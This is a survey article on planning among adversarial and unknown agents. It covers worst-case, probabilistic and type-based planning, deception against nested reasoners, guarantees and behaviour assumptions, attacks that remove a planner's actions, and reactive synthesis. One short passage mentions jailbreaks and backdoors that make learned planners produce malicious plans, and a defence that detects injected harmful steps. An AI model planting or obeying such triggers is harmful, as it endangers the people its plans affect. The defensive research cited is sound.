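# Planning among adversarial and unknown agents: how autonomous planners protect their plans, and what their guarantees are worth

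## Planning when other agents also act

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance to reach a goal. The system that chooses them is the *planner*, and it may control one robot, a fleet of robots, or a player in a poker game. Au, Kuter and Nau observe in *Planning for Interactions among Autonomous Agents* that planning research traditionally concentrated on static worlds with a single agent. But hospitals, roads and airspace contain *outside agents*, people or machines whose actions affect the plan and whose behaviour the planner does not control.

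Bui and Jamroga, in *Multi-Agent Planning with Planning Graph*, distinguish collaborative agents, who share the planner's goals, from adversarial agents, who aim to stop the planner, and indifferent agents, who cover the wide range in between. An agent is *adversarial* if it acts to make the plan fail or to use the plan for its own ends. It is *neutral* if it pursues its own goals and does not deliberately help or oppose the planner. It is *unknown* if the planner has not established its aims or ways of acting, as with most strangers a robot meets in a corridor.

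### States, actions, plans and policies

A planning problem begins with a set of *states*, each a snapshot of everything in the world that matters to the task. An *action* takes the world from one state to another if its preconditions hold, and a *goal* is the set of states that the planner's owner wants to reach. In the classical form of the problem, a *plan* is a list of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. Au and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this form. One is that each action has exactly one outcome. Another, which they call single agency, is that only the agent carrying out the plan can change the world.

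For example, a hospital robot might carry samples from a ward to the laboratory by either of two corridors. The short one takes 5 minutes if it is clear and 20 if someone has left a bed across it, because the robot discovers the bed only at the far end. The long one always takes 8 minutes. In an empty building, the best plan is "enter the short corridor, drive to the end, dock at the laboratory". Once someone else is in the building, the second step has a precondition, a clear corridor, that the robot's own actions do not ensure. The plan has no instruction for a blocked corridor.

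The usual solution is to replace the list with a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state the robot may encounter. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) describe execution as a loop in which the robot observes the current state, performs the action the policy assigns to it, and observes again. A policy can therefore cover a blocked corridor as well as a clear one. Covering every state becomes harder as the number of possible outcomes grows. Au and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building where a fast-moving child opens and closes doors. With *n* doors, each action of the robot has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so ten doors give 1,024. They can simplify this case by grouping states, since only the door of room 1 matters when the robot is leaving room 1, but grouping works less well when the positions of the other agents constrain one another.

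A simpler option is to plan for the normal case and make a new plan when something goes wrong. Ghallab and colleagues consider this reasonable where a normal case exists and the system can detect and recover from failure. It suits mistakes that are easy to undo. A robot that replans at the far end of the short corridor cannot recover the 15 minutes it lost. A policy would not help either, because the robot has to choose a corridor before it knows whether the bed is there. To choose well, it needs some representation of whoever might move the bed.

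### Four ways to represent an outside agent

The most cautious model lists what the outside agent can do without assigning likelihoods. Au and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet head-on in a hallway. The planning agent steps to its right. The other may step right, which lets both pass, or left, which lets neither pass, and the planner treats these as two possible outcomes of its own step. A *worst-case plan* must succeed against every behaviour that the model allows. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), a paper on planning for goals that unfold over time, formalises this as a strong solution, which reaches the goal against every legal strategy of the environment. A cooperative solution reaches it against at least one. If the samples must arrive within 10 minutes, taking the long corridor is a strong solution, while taking the short corridor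 is only a cooperative one.

Worst-case planning is attractive because it needs no theory of anyone's motives. The same plan covers a malicious porter, a careless porter and bad luck. But the robot always takes the long corridor, even in a hospital where beds rarely stand in the way. Bui and Jamroga also remark that infallible plans "seldom exist in practice", and they suggest settling for a plan that guarantees as many of the goals as possible. Even when a worst-case plan exists, its guarantee covers only the actions that the model counts as legal. The robot's plan can still fail if a porter locks the door to the long corridor, because the model doesn't include that action.

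A planner that treats the outside agent as chance assigns probabilities to the agent's actions. Suppose someone blocks the short corridor with a fixed probability *p*. The short corridor then takes an average of 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 5 + 15*p* minutes, which is less than the long corridor's 8 minutes whenever *p* is below 0.2. If a neutral agent blocks it on 10% of trips, the average is 6.5 minutes, and the robot saves an average of 1.5 minutes per trip by using it. If an adversary sees the plan and always blocks the short corridor, the trip takes 20 minutes. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% figure was for people who did not care which way the robot went, so it does not apply to an adversary.

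*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) examines this weakness in a standard model of planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A planner in a POMDP cannot see the state directly, so it holds a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation. An ordinary POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in the fixed rules by which the world changes. The paper gives the example of a game with two doors, where opening one wins 10 points and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. The player can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. If somebody else may be opening doors between turns, which moves the tiger at random, two growls from the same side are weaker evidence than they would be if the player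 were alone. The player also cannot learn how the other person behaves, because the noise is part of the fixed rules. For the same reason, a hospital robot built this way would still put the chance of a block at 10% after thirty blocks in a row.

A more flexible planner allows for several kinds of agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys such methods, which it calls type-based reasoning. It traces them to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 studied games whose players are unsure what sort of opponent they face. A *type* is a complete specification of behaviour that gives the probability of each action the agent might take next, based on what has happened so far. The planner starts with a probability for each type, the *prior*, and revises these probabilities as it watches the agent act.

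The outside agent may also be a rational player with goals of its own, whose choice depends on what it expects the planner to do. Game theory usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side gains by changing its own alone. If an adversary in the hospital chooses without seeing the robot's route, and gains a minute for every minute the robot loses, then in equilibrium the robot always takes the long corridor and the adversary blocks the short one with a probability of at least 0.2. If blocking also takes effort that the adversary values at 3 minutes, the adversary has no reason to block a corridor the robot never uses. In equilibrium both sides then choose at random, and the robot takes the short corridor, and the adversary blocks it, each with probability 0.2. The robot averages 8 minutes in both versions. A fixed probability of blocking could not represent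 this interaction, because the rate of blocking depends on how often the robot uses the corridor.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to using equilibria to choose actions for two reasons. First, there may be several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. In the hallway, both agents stepping right is an equilibrium and so is both stepping left, but they collide if they settle on different ones. Second, an equilibrium doesn't specify how to respond to an agent who departs from it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer that the planner predict what the other agent will do and choose the best response, which again involves reasoning about types.

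### Inferring the type of an agent

Suppose the robot considers two types. The adversarial type always blocks the short corridor, and the neutral type blocks it on 10% of trips. The robot gives the adversarial type a prior of 10%, so the probability of a block on the first trip is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. The short corridor then takes an average of 5 + 15 × 0.19 = 7.85 minutes. The long corridor takes nine seconds more, so the robot chooses the short one.

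The robot finds a bed blocking the short corridor. It then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Of the 0.19 chance of a block, 0.10 came from the adversarial type, so the probability of that type is now 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53. The chance of a block on the next trip rises to roughly 0.57, and the average time for the short corridor rises to 13.6 minutes, so the robot switches to the long corridor after one blocked trip. Albrecht and Stone consider this speed the main strength of the method, and it depends on the planner's list including the true type or one sufficiently like it.

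The prior matters more than the quick switch suggests. The robot prefers the short corridor as long as it gives the adversarial type a probability below one ninth, about 0.11. If it had started at 0.12, it would have taken the long corridor on the first trip, learned nothing about the short one, and had no reason to choose differently on the second. A robot that looks several trips ahead might try the short corridor once to learn about the porter. A robot that plans one trip at a time would keep avoiding the short corridor, even if the porter were harmless. Albrecht and Stone report experiments in which the prior had lasting effects on how well the planning agent did.

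An adversary who understands the inference can defeat it by imitating a neutral agent. The crudest way is to leave the corridor clear once. The robot's adversarial type always blocks, so a single clear passage reduces that type's probability to zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, no later evidence can raise it. The adversary can then block every trip for a month, and the robot will attribute each block to chance. Albrecht and Stone cite a theorem of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that a planner's predictions come to match the truth if its beliefs assign some probability to every event that can really happen. That condition fails here because neither of the robot's types assigns any probability to an endless run of blocks that starts after a clear passage.

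Softening the adversarial type, so that it blocks 99% of the time instead of always, helps only to a limited extent. One clear passage now cuts the type's probability from 10% to about 0.1%. When the adversary then starts to block, the probability rises to 1.2% after one block and 10.8% after two, just short of the level at which the robot would change corridors. The robot switches to the long corridor only after the third block. By then, its four trips have taken 65 minutes instead of the 32 they would have taken by the long corridor, and the adversary has had to let it through only once.

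A patient adversary does even better by blocking one routine trip in ten at random, as a neutral agent would, and waiting for the trip on which the robot is carrying blood for an emergency. Until then, the adversary and a neutral porter produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so no amount of routine data can tell them apart. The robot could add a type that waits and then strikes to its list, but watching routine trips would never change that type's probability. It is more sensible for the robot to keep the emergency route secret or take the long corridor on emergency trips, which adds at most 3 minutes, because neither requires it to identify the agent. Poker players use the same kind of trick as the adversary when they disguise their habits from a program that is learning to exploit them.

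Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced, try to address this problem by including a model of the other agent in the state. The model may contain that agent's preferences and beliefs, including its beliefs about the planner. After each step, the planner has to infer what the other agent probably did, what it probably saw, and how it will have revised its beliefs as a result. The framework makes two independence assumptions: no agent can observe another's model directly, and no agent can alter that model except by changing the world in ways the other can observe.

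Beliefs about beliefs can nest without end, so usable versions stop at a fixed level. A level-0 robot treats the porter as noise. A hostile level-1 porter models the robot as level 0, predicts that it will keep using the short corridor however often it meets a bed there, and blocks every trip. A level-2 robot can anticipate this porter and take the long corridor. The computation grows quickly with the number of levels. With at most *M* models at each level, a planner at level *l* has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels, and each of those is already hard to solve. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), which proposes a lighter method, says the full framework requires a prohibitive amount of computation because the space of possible beliefs is enormous and the number of policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon. It adds that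 nested reasoning makes both problems worse.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that an agent that reasons to any finite level may still fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. If there were no limit on the levels, each agent would have to model the other agent's model of it, which leads to the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains how finite depth allows deception. An agent that reasons one level deeper than its opponent can manipulate it by choosing actions from which the opponent will draw false conclusions.

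In their remedy, the shallower agent compares what it sees with what its models predicted, rather than trying to out-think the deceiver. When the mismatch grows too large, it stops trusting its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy that penalizes manipulation, such as walking away from the game. If the agent blocking the hospital robot is neutral, ten blocks in a row have a probability of one in ten billion. That is reason enough for the robot to drop the neutral model, even if it gives the only other explanation it considers a probability of zero. Alon and colleagues report that deeper reasoners exploited the agent less in the two games on which they tested the mechanism. They admit that a deeper reasoner can also account for the detector, although doing so limits how much it can exploit the agent. The porter who blocks one trip in ten until the emergency would never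 trigger the detector.

### Guarantees, integrity and assurance

A *guarantee* is a claim about a plan, backed by proof or by statistics, together with the assumptions under which the claim holds. For the long corridor, the claim is that the robot arrives within 8 minutes, and the assumption is that nobody obstructs the corridor. This is a *behaviour assumption*, a statement about what outside agents will or will not do, on which the plan depends. If a porter locks the door, that is an *assumption violation*, and the robot is no longer guaranteed to arrive within 8 minutes, even though the proof contains no error.

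*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) formalizes this dependence. A problem in its framework consists of an assumption about the environment and a goal for the agent, and a solution is a strategy that reaches the goal provided the assumption holds. At least one possible behaviour of the environment must satisfy the assumption, because otherwise every strategy would count as a solution. Even when this condition is met, the more an assumption rules out, the easier the proof becomes and the less the result covers. The paper's assumptions typically describe physical space, for example that a robot leaving Room 1 can only end up in certain rooms, and walls make such an assumption reliable. An assumption about people's behaviour holds only as long as they go on behaving that way, and an adversary who learns of it has a reason to violate it.

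A plan can go wrong even when every timing guarantee holds. The robot might arrive on time at a storeroom because someone sent it a false message that the laboratory had moved there, or it might stay on schedule by pushing an occupied bed aside. A plan has *integrity* if it still serves its owner's goal, within the limits its owner has set, whatever outside agents do or report. Reports matter as much as actions because an adversary who cannot block the long corridor may get the same result by announcing that it is closed.

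Engineers who have to persuade a regulator or a customer that a system is fit for use often write an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim about the system, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and the assumptions behind it. For the hospital robot, the claim might be that routine deliveries by the short corridor average less than 8 minutes. The argument is that the average is 5 + 15*p* and that *p* is well below 0.2. The evidence might be timing tests and a log of 400 trips with 40 blocks, which puts *p* between about 0.07 and 0.13 with 95% confidence. The assumptions include that future traffic will resemble the traffic in the log and that nobody blocks the corridor because the robot is coming. Another 4,000 trips would narrow the range for *p* but would not support that last assumption, though writing it down at least lets a reviewer question it.

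Arguments about safe planning often conflate whether the plan follows from the model, whether the model is true, and what happens if it is not. These questions need different kinds of answer. Mathematics can settle whether the plan follows from the model. For example, anyone can check that the short corridor is better given *p* = 0.1. We can test whether the model is true only by observing the world, and never completely. Ghallab and colleagues point out that even a model with all six outcomes of a die omits the throw that rolls off the board and under the table.

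A designer can prepare a system for a false model without knowing in advance which assumption will fail. One way is to add a *run-time monitor*, a component that checks during execution whether a stated assumption still holds. Suppose the robot starts each day in the short corridor and switches to the long one for the rest of the day once it meets two blocks within five consecutive trips. If the porter is neutral, any given run of five trips has about an 8% chance of triggering the rule needlessly. But the robot can never finish the day more than 24 minutes behind one that used the long corridor throughout. Each block puts it 12 minutes further behind and each clear trip recovers 3, so when blocks are too far apart to trigger the rule, the clear trips between them make up the lost time. This bound holds whether the porter is neutral or adversarial, but it still requires that the long corridor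 stay open and that a blocked trip take no more than 20 minutes. The rule does not help with the emergency delivery, for which even one block is too many.

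## A plan that must work whatever the other agent does

In robot soccer, the other team is trying to make the plan fail. *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bowling, 2001) presents two planning algorithms, designed with such domains in mind, that explicitly consider the outside agents' actions. The planner needs a list of the actions those agents can take in each state, and of the states that each combination of its action and theirs may lead to. The stronger algorithm looks for a plan that reaches the goal even if the outside agents know the plan and use any action on the list to stop it.

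### Universal plans

Both algorithms produce a *universal plan*, an idea that Schoppers introduced in 1987. For each state it covers, the plan gives a set of actions that help towards the goal. It is a policy, except that it may list several actions for a state, and the agent picks one.

Earlier universal planners did not list outside agents' actions separately. If somebody might hold a door shut, the planner's model recorded only that opening the door sometimes fails. In a *strong* plan, every possible outcome of every action leads closer to the goal, so the agent reaches it within a fixed number of steps. In an *optimistic* plan, each action needs at least one outcome that leads closer. A *strong cyclic* plan may contain loops, but it never enters a state from which the goal is unreachable, and it succeeds if every loop eventually ends.

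Planning researchers call this condition the *fairness assumption*, and it is harmless when chance decides the outcome. A gripper that drops a cup one time in three will pick it up sooner or later if it keeps trying. In the standard form, which appears in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), if an agent performs an action infinitely often, each of the action's possible effects occurs infinitely often. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) also defines strong cyclic solutions under a fairness assumption. But if an adversary decides the outcome, fairness becomes an assumption about the adversary's behaviour, which the adversary has every reason to violate. A robot following a strong cyclic plan to try a door until it opens will stay there for as long as someone holds the door shut.

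### Fair states and the five-state example

Jensen and colleagues explain their remedy with a five-state problem. The planner starts in I and must reach G. From I, it can play + to go to F or − to go to U. In F and in U, the planner and the outside agent each choose a sign at the same time, and the planner reaches G if the signs differ. If the signs match in F, the planner stays there and can try again. In U, two pluses leave it in U, but two minuses send it to D, a dead end.

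No strong plan exists, because the outside agent may match the planner's sign every time. An ordinary strong cyclic planner produces a plan that allows both signs in I, both in F, and only + in U, where + may lead to G and never leads to D. An adversary can defeat this plan by always playing + in U. To leave U, the planner would have to play −, which the plan rules out because of the dead end D.

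The remedy is to require that every state in the plan be fair. A state is *fair*, relative to a set of states that the plan already covers, if for every action open to the outside agent the plan contains an action that may lead into that set. The planner does not get to see the outside agent's action before it chooses. The definition requires only that a suitable action be in the plan. (It also has nothing to do with the fairness assumption, despite the name.)

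The algorithm searches backwards from the goal. It first finds F and U, because either can lead to G in one step and both are fair as long as the planner may use both signs. It then removes any action that could lead outside the states found so far. Playing − in U could lead to D, so the algorithm removes that action. Only + remains in U, and if the outside agent also plays +, the planner has no action left there that leads to G. U is therefore no longer fair, and the algorithm drops it. F keeps both signs because a failed attempt there leads only back to F.

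In the next round, the algorithm looks for states that can lead to F or G. It finds I, from which + leads to F. It also finds U again and drops it for the same reason. The plan now covers the starting state, so the search ends with + in I and either sign in F. In larger problems, a loop may run through several layers of states, so if pruning leaves nothing in a round, the algorithm adds another layer and tries again. It reports failure only when there are no more states to add.

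The other new algorithm produces an *optimistic adversarial* plan, which excludes unfair states but allows dead ends. In this example, both this algorithm and ordinary optimistic planning keep U with both signs. The table gives the chance of reaching G when the planner picks with equal probability among the actions its plan lists, against an adversary that knows the plan and plays as well as possible.

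| Plan | Outside agent picks signs at random | Adversary picks at the same moment | Adversary sees the planner's sign first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | no such plan | no such plan | no such plan |
| Optimistic (either version) | 83% | 75% | 0% |
| Strong cyclic | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Strong cyclic adversarial | 100% | 100% | 0% |

### Why random choice works

Jensen and colleagues prove that a strong cyclic adversarial plan eventually reaches the goal from any state it covers if the planner chooses at random among the listed actions. They assign each state a level, which is the number of search layers between that state and the goal. Every state in the plan is fair, so whatever the outside agent does, at least one listed action may lead to a lower level, and a random choice has some chance of picking it. Let *p* be the smallest such chance in the plan and *m* the highest level. The planner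 then reaches the goal within *m* steps with probability at least *p*ᵐ. If it fails, it is still in a state that the plan covers, so it can try again with at least the same chance. The probability of *n* failures in a row is at most (1 − *p*ᵐ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

In F, a random sign differs from the adversary's half the time, whichever sign the adversary picks. Knowing the plan and the planner's earlier choices doesn't help the adversary. The planner waits two steps on average, and the chance that it is still waiting after ten steps is 1 in 1,024.

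The theorem is not useful for judging whether a plan will meet a deadline. If the planner had to pass through ten states like F in a row, it would need 20 steps on average, but the bound in the proof guarantees a 50% chance of success only after about 7,100 steps. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* similarly notes that, under the fairness assumption, an agent eventually leaves a loop, but there is no limit on how many times it may go round first. An owner with a deadline has to calculate separately the chance of meeting it.

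Jensen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a longer version of the example with two rows of states. In the lower row, the planner can play either sign and advances when the signs differ. It can also switch to the upper row, where it can play only + and an adversary can stop it for good. With 65,536 states, the algorithm found a plan in under 32 seconds on a 500 MHz Pentium III, about twice the time ordinary strong cyclic planning took. The ordinary plan includes the switch to the upper row. With *N* states, its chance of success against an adversary is less than 2/3 raised to the power *N*/2 − 1, or under 3% for 20 states and less than 1 in 280,000 for 64.

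The regularity of this domain accounts for much of the speed. The planner stores sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams (the OBDDs of the title), which are compact graphs that represent Boolean functions. The largest plan needed only 38 nodes. A less repetitive problem might not compress nearly as well.

### An adversary who moves second

The theorem fails if the adversary can see the planner's sign before choosing its own. The adversary can then copy the sign each time and keep the planner in F forever. A soccer robot that visibly turns before it kicks gives its opponent this advantage, even if a perfect random number generator chose the direction.

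In a fair state, the planner has a good action against each action the outside agent might take, though it may need a different one each time. If the adversary moves second, the planner needs a single action that is good against all of them, as in a strong plan. The model of Jensen and colleagues has all agents act at once and assumes that neither side's choice affects which actions are open to the other. *Concurrent Reachability Games*, by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, states the stronger condition that the theorem needs, that both players choose "independently and simultaneously". Randomness no longer helps once the players take turns, because both sides in a turn-based game of this kind have optimal strategies that involve no random choice, according to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012).

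The plans with zeros in the last column of the table differ in what can go wrong. The optimistic plan can end in D, while both strong cyclic plans only keep the planner waiting. Some owners care mainly about avoiding bad states, and *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* gives the example of a self-driving car that must never crash into a wall. A planner stuck in F still does what such an owner mainly wants.

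The 1998 version of *Concurrent Reachability Games* distinguishes three strengths of guarantee for simultaneous play. A player wins *surely* if every possible course of the game reaches the target, and *almost surely* if the game reaches it with probability 1. A player wins *limit-surely* if, for any margin of error, some strategy reaches the target with a probability within that margin of 1. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) gives the children's game of matching pennies as an example of a game that a player can win almost surely, by choosing both moves with equal probability.

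U is a case of limit-sure winning. Suppose the planner plays − in U only 1% of the time, at random. If the adversary keeps playing +, the planner escapes to G after 100 steps on average. If the adversary ever plays −, the planner reaches G with probability 99% and D with probability 1%. The planner can make the risk of D as small as it likes by playing − less often, but the wait may be longer and the risk never disappears. The algorithm drops U anyway, because it accepts only states from which success is certain in the long run. This does no harm here, since F is available. If U were the only route to G, the algorithm would report failure even though the planner could win 99 times in 100.

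The proof also relies on chance in another way. A fair state needs an action that *may* lead closer to the goal, so even a favourable pair of actions can have several outcomes, and the proof assumes that each has a positive probability. This makes no difference in the five-state example, where each pair of signs has exactly one result. But if a soccer robot's shot can go in or hit the post, and somebody the model leaves out is moving the posts, the robot may never score. The theorem therefore doesn't need the fairness assumption for the agents on the planner's list, but still needs it for everything else.

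### Planning when agents take turns

Bui and Jamroga assume that the agents take turns, that everyone knows the full situation, and that the outcome of every action is certain. They start from Graphplan, a planner that lays out a problem in alternating layers: the facts that hold at the start, the actions these facts allow, the facts those actions could produce, and so on. Graphplan needs little change for collaborative agents. It treats the group as one agent but has to record who performs each action. Otherwise, in a domain where rockets carry cargo, it might have two agents drill the same hole in a fuel tank.

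Against an adversary, the planner looks for *good* states. A state in the last layer is good if it contains all the goals. In earlier layers, a state where the planner moves is good if at least one move leads to a good state, and a state where the adversary moves is good only if every legal move leads to one. A plan built this way works against an adversary who sees each move. However, F is not a good state, so if the adversary moved second in the five-state problem, this planner would find no infallible plan.

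Such plans are also large. They need an instruction for every state the adversary might bring about, so their size grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas a single agent's plan grows linearly. Search time depends heavily on the direction of search, and the faster direction varies with the problem. On a problem with few facts but many steps, searching forward from the start took Bui and Jamroga 120 seconds, and searching backward from the goals took 6 seconds. On a short problem with many facts, forward search took 5 seconds and backward search took more than 10 minutes.

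When no plan is infallible, the owner gives each goal a weight, and the planner chooses the plan whose achieved goals have the highest total weight in the worst case. A plan certain to deliver one of two pieces of cargo is better than one that might deliver neither. The planner may also stop early if continuing would risk what it has already achieved. In the algorithm, stopping ends the game for everyone, so the adversary can't take the cargo back. Outside the model, the adversary could keep acting after the planner stops.

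For indifferent agents, the algorithm stores each state's value to every agent and assumes that each agent, on its turn, picks what is best for itself. Suppose a move leaves a neighbour with two options. The first is worth 3 to the neighbour and 10 to the planner, and the second is worth 2 and 0. The algorithm values the move at 10, because it predicts that the neighbour will choose the first option. A worst-case planner would value the move at 0 and choose a safe alternative worth 6. If the planner has misjudged the neighbour's preferences by slightly more than a point, it may end up with nothing. Bui and Jamroga assume that every agent's goals are public, which is seldom true of strangers.

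If the agents are willing to communicate, the planner can look for a coalition instead. It finds the largest groups whose goals don't conflict, treats each group as a single agent, and joins the one where it can expect the best result. The planner can achieve more this way than it could alone, but only if its partners carry out their part of the plan.

### Attacks on planners that expect no adversary

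Many widely used planners do not account for adversaries. In *Adversarial Planning*, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when an adversary removes a few of the actions available to such a planner. An *offline* attack removes them before planning begins, while an *online* attack removes them as the agent carries out its plan, for example by putting up a wall in its path.

Finding the most damaging set of removals is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. The adversary therefore practises on small problems from the same domain. For each one, it tries every removal, finds the most damaging one, and stores the few steps around it as a pattern, ignoring the names of the objects. When it attacks a large problem offline, it runs a simple planner to guess where the victim's search will go, and removes an action whenever it recognises a stored pattern. In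 a domain where planes carry cargo, one pattern is two flights followed by an unloading, and the adversary removes the unloading.

The online tests used D* Lite, a path-finding algorithm for robots that replan as they move, in random mazes. An adversary who knew the agent's position, goal, search heuristic and next step lengthened or closed the route in 66.9% of mazes by using one wall and in 82.7% by using two. An adversary who knew only the position and goal did almost as well, at 60.4% and 82.8%, because an agent in a maze has few possible next steps, which makes guessing easy. But the detours were often short, with one wall adding about 2.5 steps on average.

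The offline tests used Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner, in seven domains. The adversary could remove up to four actions. It knew the rules of the domain, the starting state and the goal, but not how the planner worked. It succeeded in 95% of problems in one competition domain, Floortile, and in all problems in two others, factory scheduling and ground traffic at an airport modelled on Munich. In the airport problems, removing two actions was enough to leave no plan. The lowest success rate was 41.7%, for moving and processing data in a computer network. Vie and colleagues summarize the results as a success rate of 60% to 95% in some domains for an adversary who knows the agent's state and goal.

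The network problems were more robust because they split into independent parts, so a missing action disrupts only one part. With six actions removed, the average plan cost in this domain even fell slightly, because Fast Downward does not guarantee the best plan and the removals forced it to search elsewhere. Vie and colleagues suspect that vulnerability depends more on the problem than on the planning algorithm. If so, replacing the planner would help less than adding a second route or a spare machine.

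These experiments edited the planner's input, whereas a real adversary would have to find some way to block the actions, though sometimes a false report is enough. Vie and colleagues recall that the artist Simon Weckert carried 99 phones along an empty street, which made mapping software report a traffic jam and steer drivers away. The attack affected the integrity of the drivers' plans without blocking the street.

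A worst-case planner would resist these attacks only if its model included the removals. An adversary who can remove any 3 of 500 actions has about 20.7 million possible combinations, and the model would have to cover all of them. If every plan needs a particular action and the adversary may remove it, the planner can only report that no safe plan exists.

Vie and colleagues left defences to future work, and training agents under the attack is not an easy substitute. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained agents by having them play against themselves (self-play) and had an adversary remove some of their moves. In one test, a prey agent on a 5 × 5 grid tried to reach a goal before a predator caught it. Its average reward fell from 0.70 to 0.04 when each move was unavailable 30% of the time at random, and to −0.58 when a trained adversary chose what to remove in each position. Removing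 the same move in every position did almost no harm, because the prey found other ways to reach the goal. In a small poker game where both kinds of removal affected the same number of positions, the trained adversary did more than twice as much damage as random removal. Learners in another poker game did not recover after further training under the attack. These games are small, but the comparison with random removal suggests that much of the harm comes from which actions the adversary chooses to remove.

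Other recent work deals with threats specific to planners built on learned models. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 500 papers. The threats to planning it lists include jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety rules, and backdoors, hidden triggers that produce malicious plans. *PROTEA* (2026) presents a defence that checks a robot's plan for harmful steps, such as fire hazards, that an attacker has mixed in with harmless ones. This defence looks for actions that should not be there, whereas the attack of Vie and colleagues takes actions away.

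### The cost of planning for the worst

A worst-case planner may find no plan for a problem that would be easy if the outside agents were neutral. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a new planner for strong plans, and its test problems show how common this is. In the paper's model, the environment picks the outcome after it sees the action, so a strong plan works even against an adversary who moves second. In two of the eight test domains, an action such as changing a tyre could fail and leave everything as it was. An adversary who can make the same action fail every time can block any plan that needs it, and only 3 of the 30 problems in these domains had a strong plan. When Aminof and colleagues removed the failures from the model, 27 of the 30 had one. Removing them amounts to a behaviour assumption that nobody will interfere with the tyre change.

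The new planner solved all 213 test problems that then had strong plans, the slowest in 12.2 seconds. PR2, an established planner, solved 204 of them within a limit of 30 minutes. The new planner also proved that the nine remaining problems had no strong plan, taking under four seconds for each. But strong planning is EXPTIME-complete, so for any algorithm, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case.

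For problems without a strong plan, Aminof and colleagues use *best-effort* plans. Such a plan follows a strong plan from every state that has one. From other states it follows a plan that might succeed, if there is one. No other plan does at least as well against every behaviour of the environment and better against some. A best-effort plan always exists, but the standard can be undemanding. In the five-state example, if the adversary sees the planner's sign, a best-effort plan may go to U and play −, even though it might end in D, because there is a behaviour against which only that choice succeeds. *With a little help from your friends* (2023) uses a finer measure. It counts the moves, called Jokers, on which the player needs its opponent's help. A planner that always plays the same sign in F needs one Joker. If the choices are simultaneous, a planner that picks its sign at random needs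 none.

Worst-case planning can also produce a needlessly poor plan, and best-effort planning does not fix this. When a strong plan exists, the best-effort plans are exactly the strong ones, so the hospital robot with a 10-minute limit would still always take the long corridor.

The same thing can happen in the five-state example. Suppose F were ten steps from I, U were still one step away, and the outside agent were neutral and chose its signs at random. The planner could go to U and play + until it got through, which would take it to G in 3 steps on average, compared with 12 by way of F. The adversarial planner would still choose F, because an adversary could trap it in U. But if there were a passage from U to F, the same algorithm would keep U and send the planner through it, since the passage would lead to a covered state whatever the outside agent did.

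## A robot controller built on stated assumptions about its surroundings

If a robot's only route runs through a door that someone else can hold shut, a worst-case planner finds no plan. But most doors open eventually, and an engineer may be willing to assume that this one will. In *reactive synthesis*, the engineer writes the assumption and the robot's requirements in logic, and a program builds a controller from them. The controller comes with a proof that it meets the requirements as long as the assumption holds.

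### Synthesis as a game

The program treats the problem as a game between a *system* player, the controller, and an *environment* player, which is everything else, including people. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, each player has its own yes-or-no variables, and in every round the environment sets its variables before the system does. The game never ends, because a lift or a delivery robot has no last task. A strategy assigns a choice to every possible history. A controller *realizes* a specification if the specification holds whatever strategy the environment uses. A specification that no controller can realize is *unrealizable*.

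The specification is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds in every round from now on, F *p* means that it holds now or in some later round, and X *p* means that it holds in the next round. GF *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens.

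Suppose the hospital robot has to take samples through a door that a porter controls. The porter controls the variable *open*, and the robot controls *deliver*, which is true in any round in which it goes through the door with a load. The robot must never drive into a closed door, which is G(*deliver* → *open*), and it must keep making deliveries, which is GF *deliver*. Without an assumption, these requirements are unrealizable, because the porter can keep the door shut. If the engineer assumes GF *open*, a simple controller meets them by waiting beside the door and going through whenever it opens. A strong cyclic plan also keeps waiting for the door to open, but it relies on a general fairness assumption, whereas here the engineer has stated what the porter must do.

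*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) explains that liveness assumptions exist to let a controller wait for events in this way. It also describes a simple check on any assumption, which is to remove it and see whether the specification is still realizable. If it is, the assumption was superfluous and may point to a mistake elsewhere. GF *open* passes, because the specification is unrealizable without it. But this only shows that the proof depends on the porter, who may not cooperate. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make synthesis succeed, rather than to describe the real surroundings.

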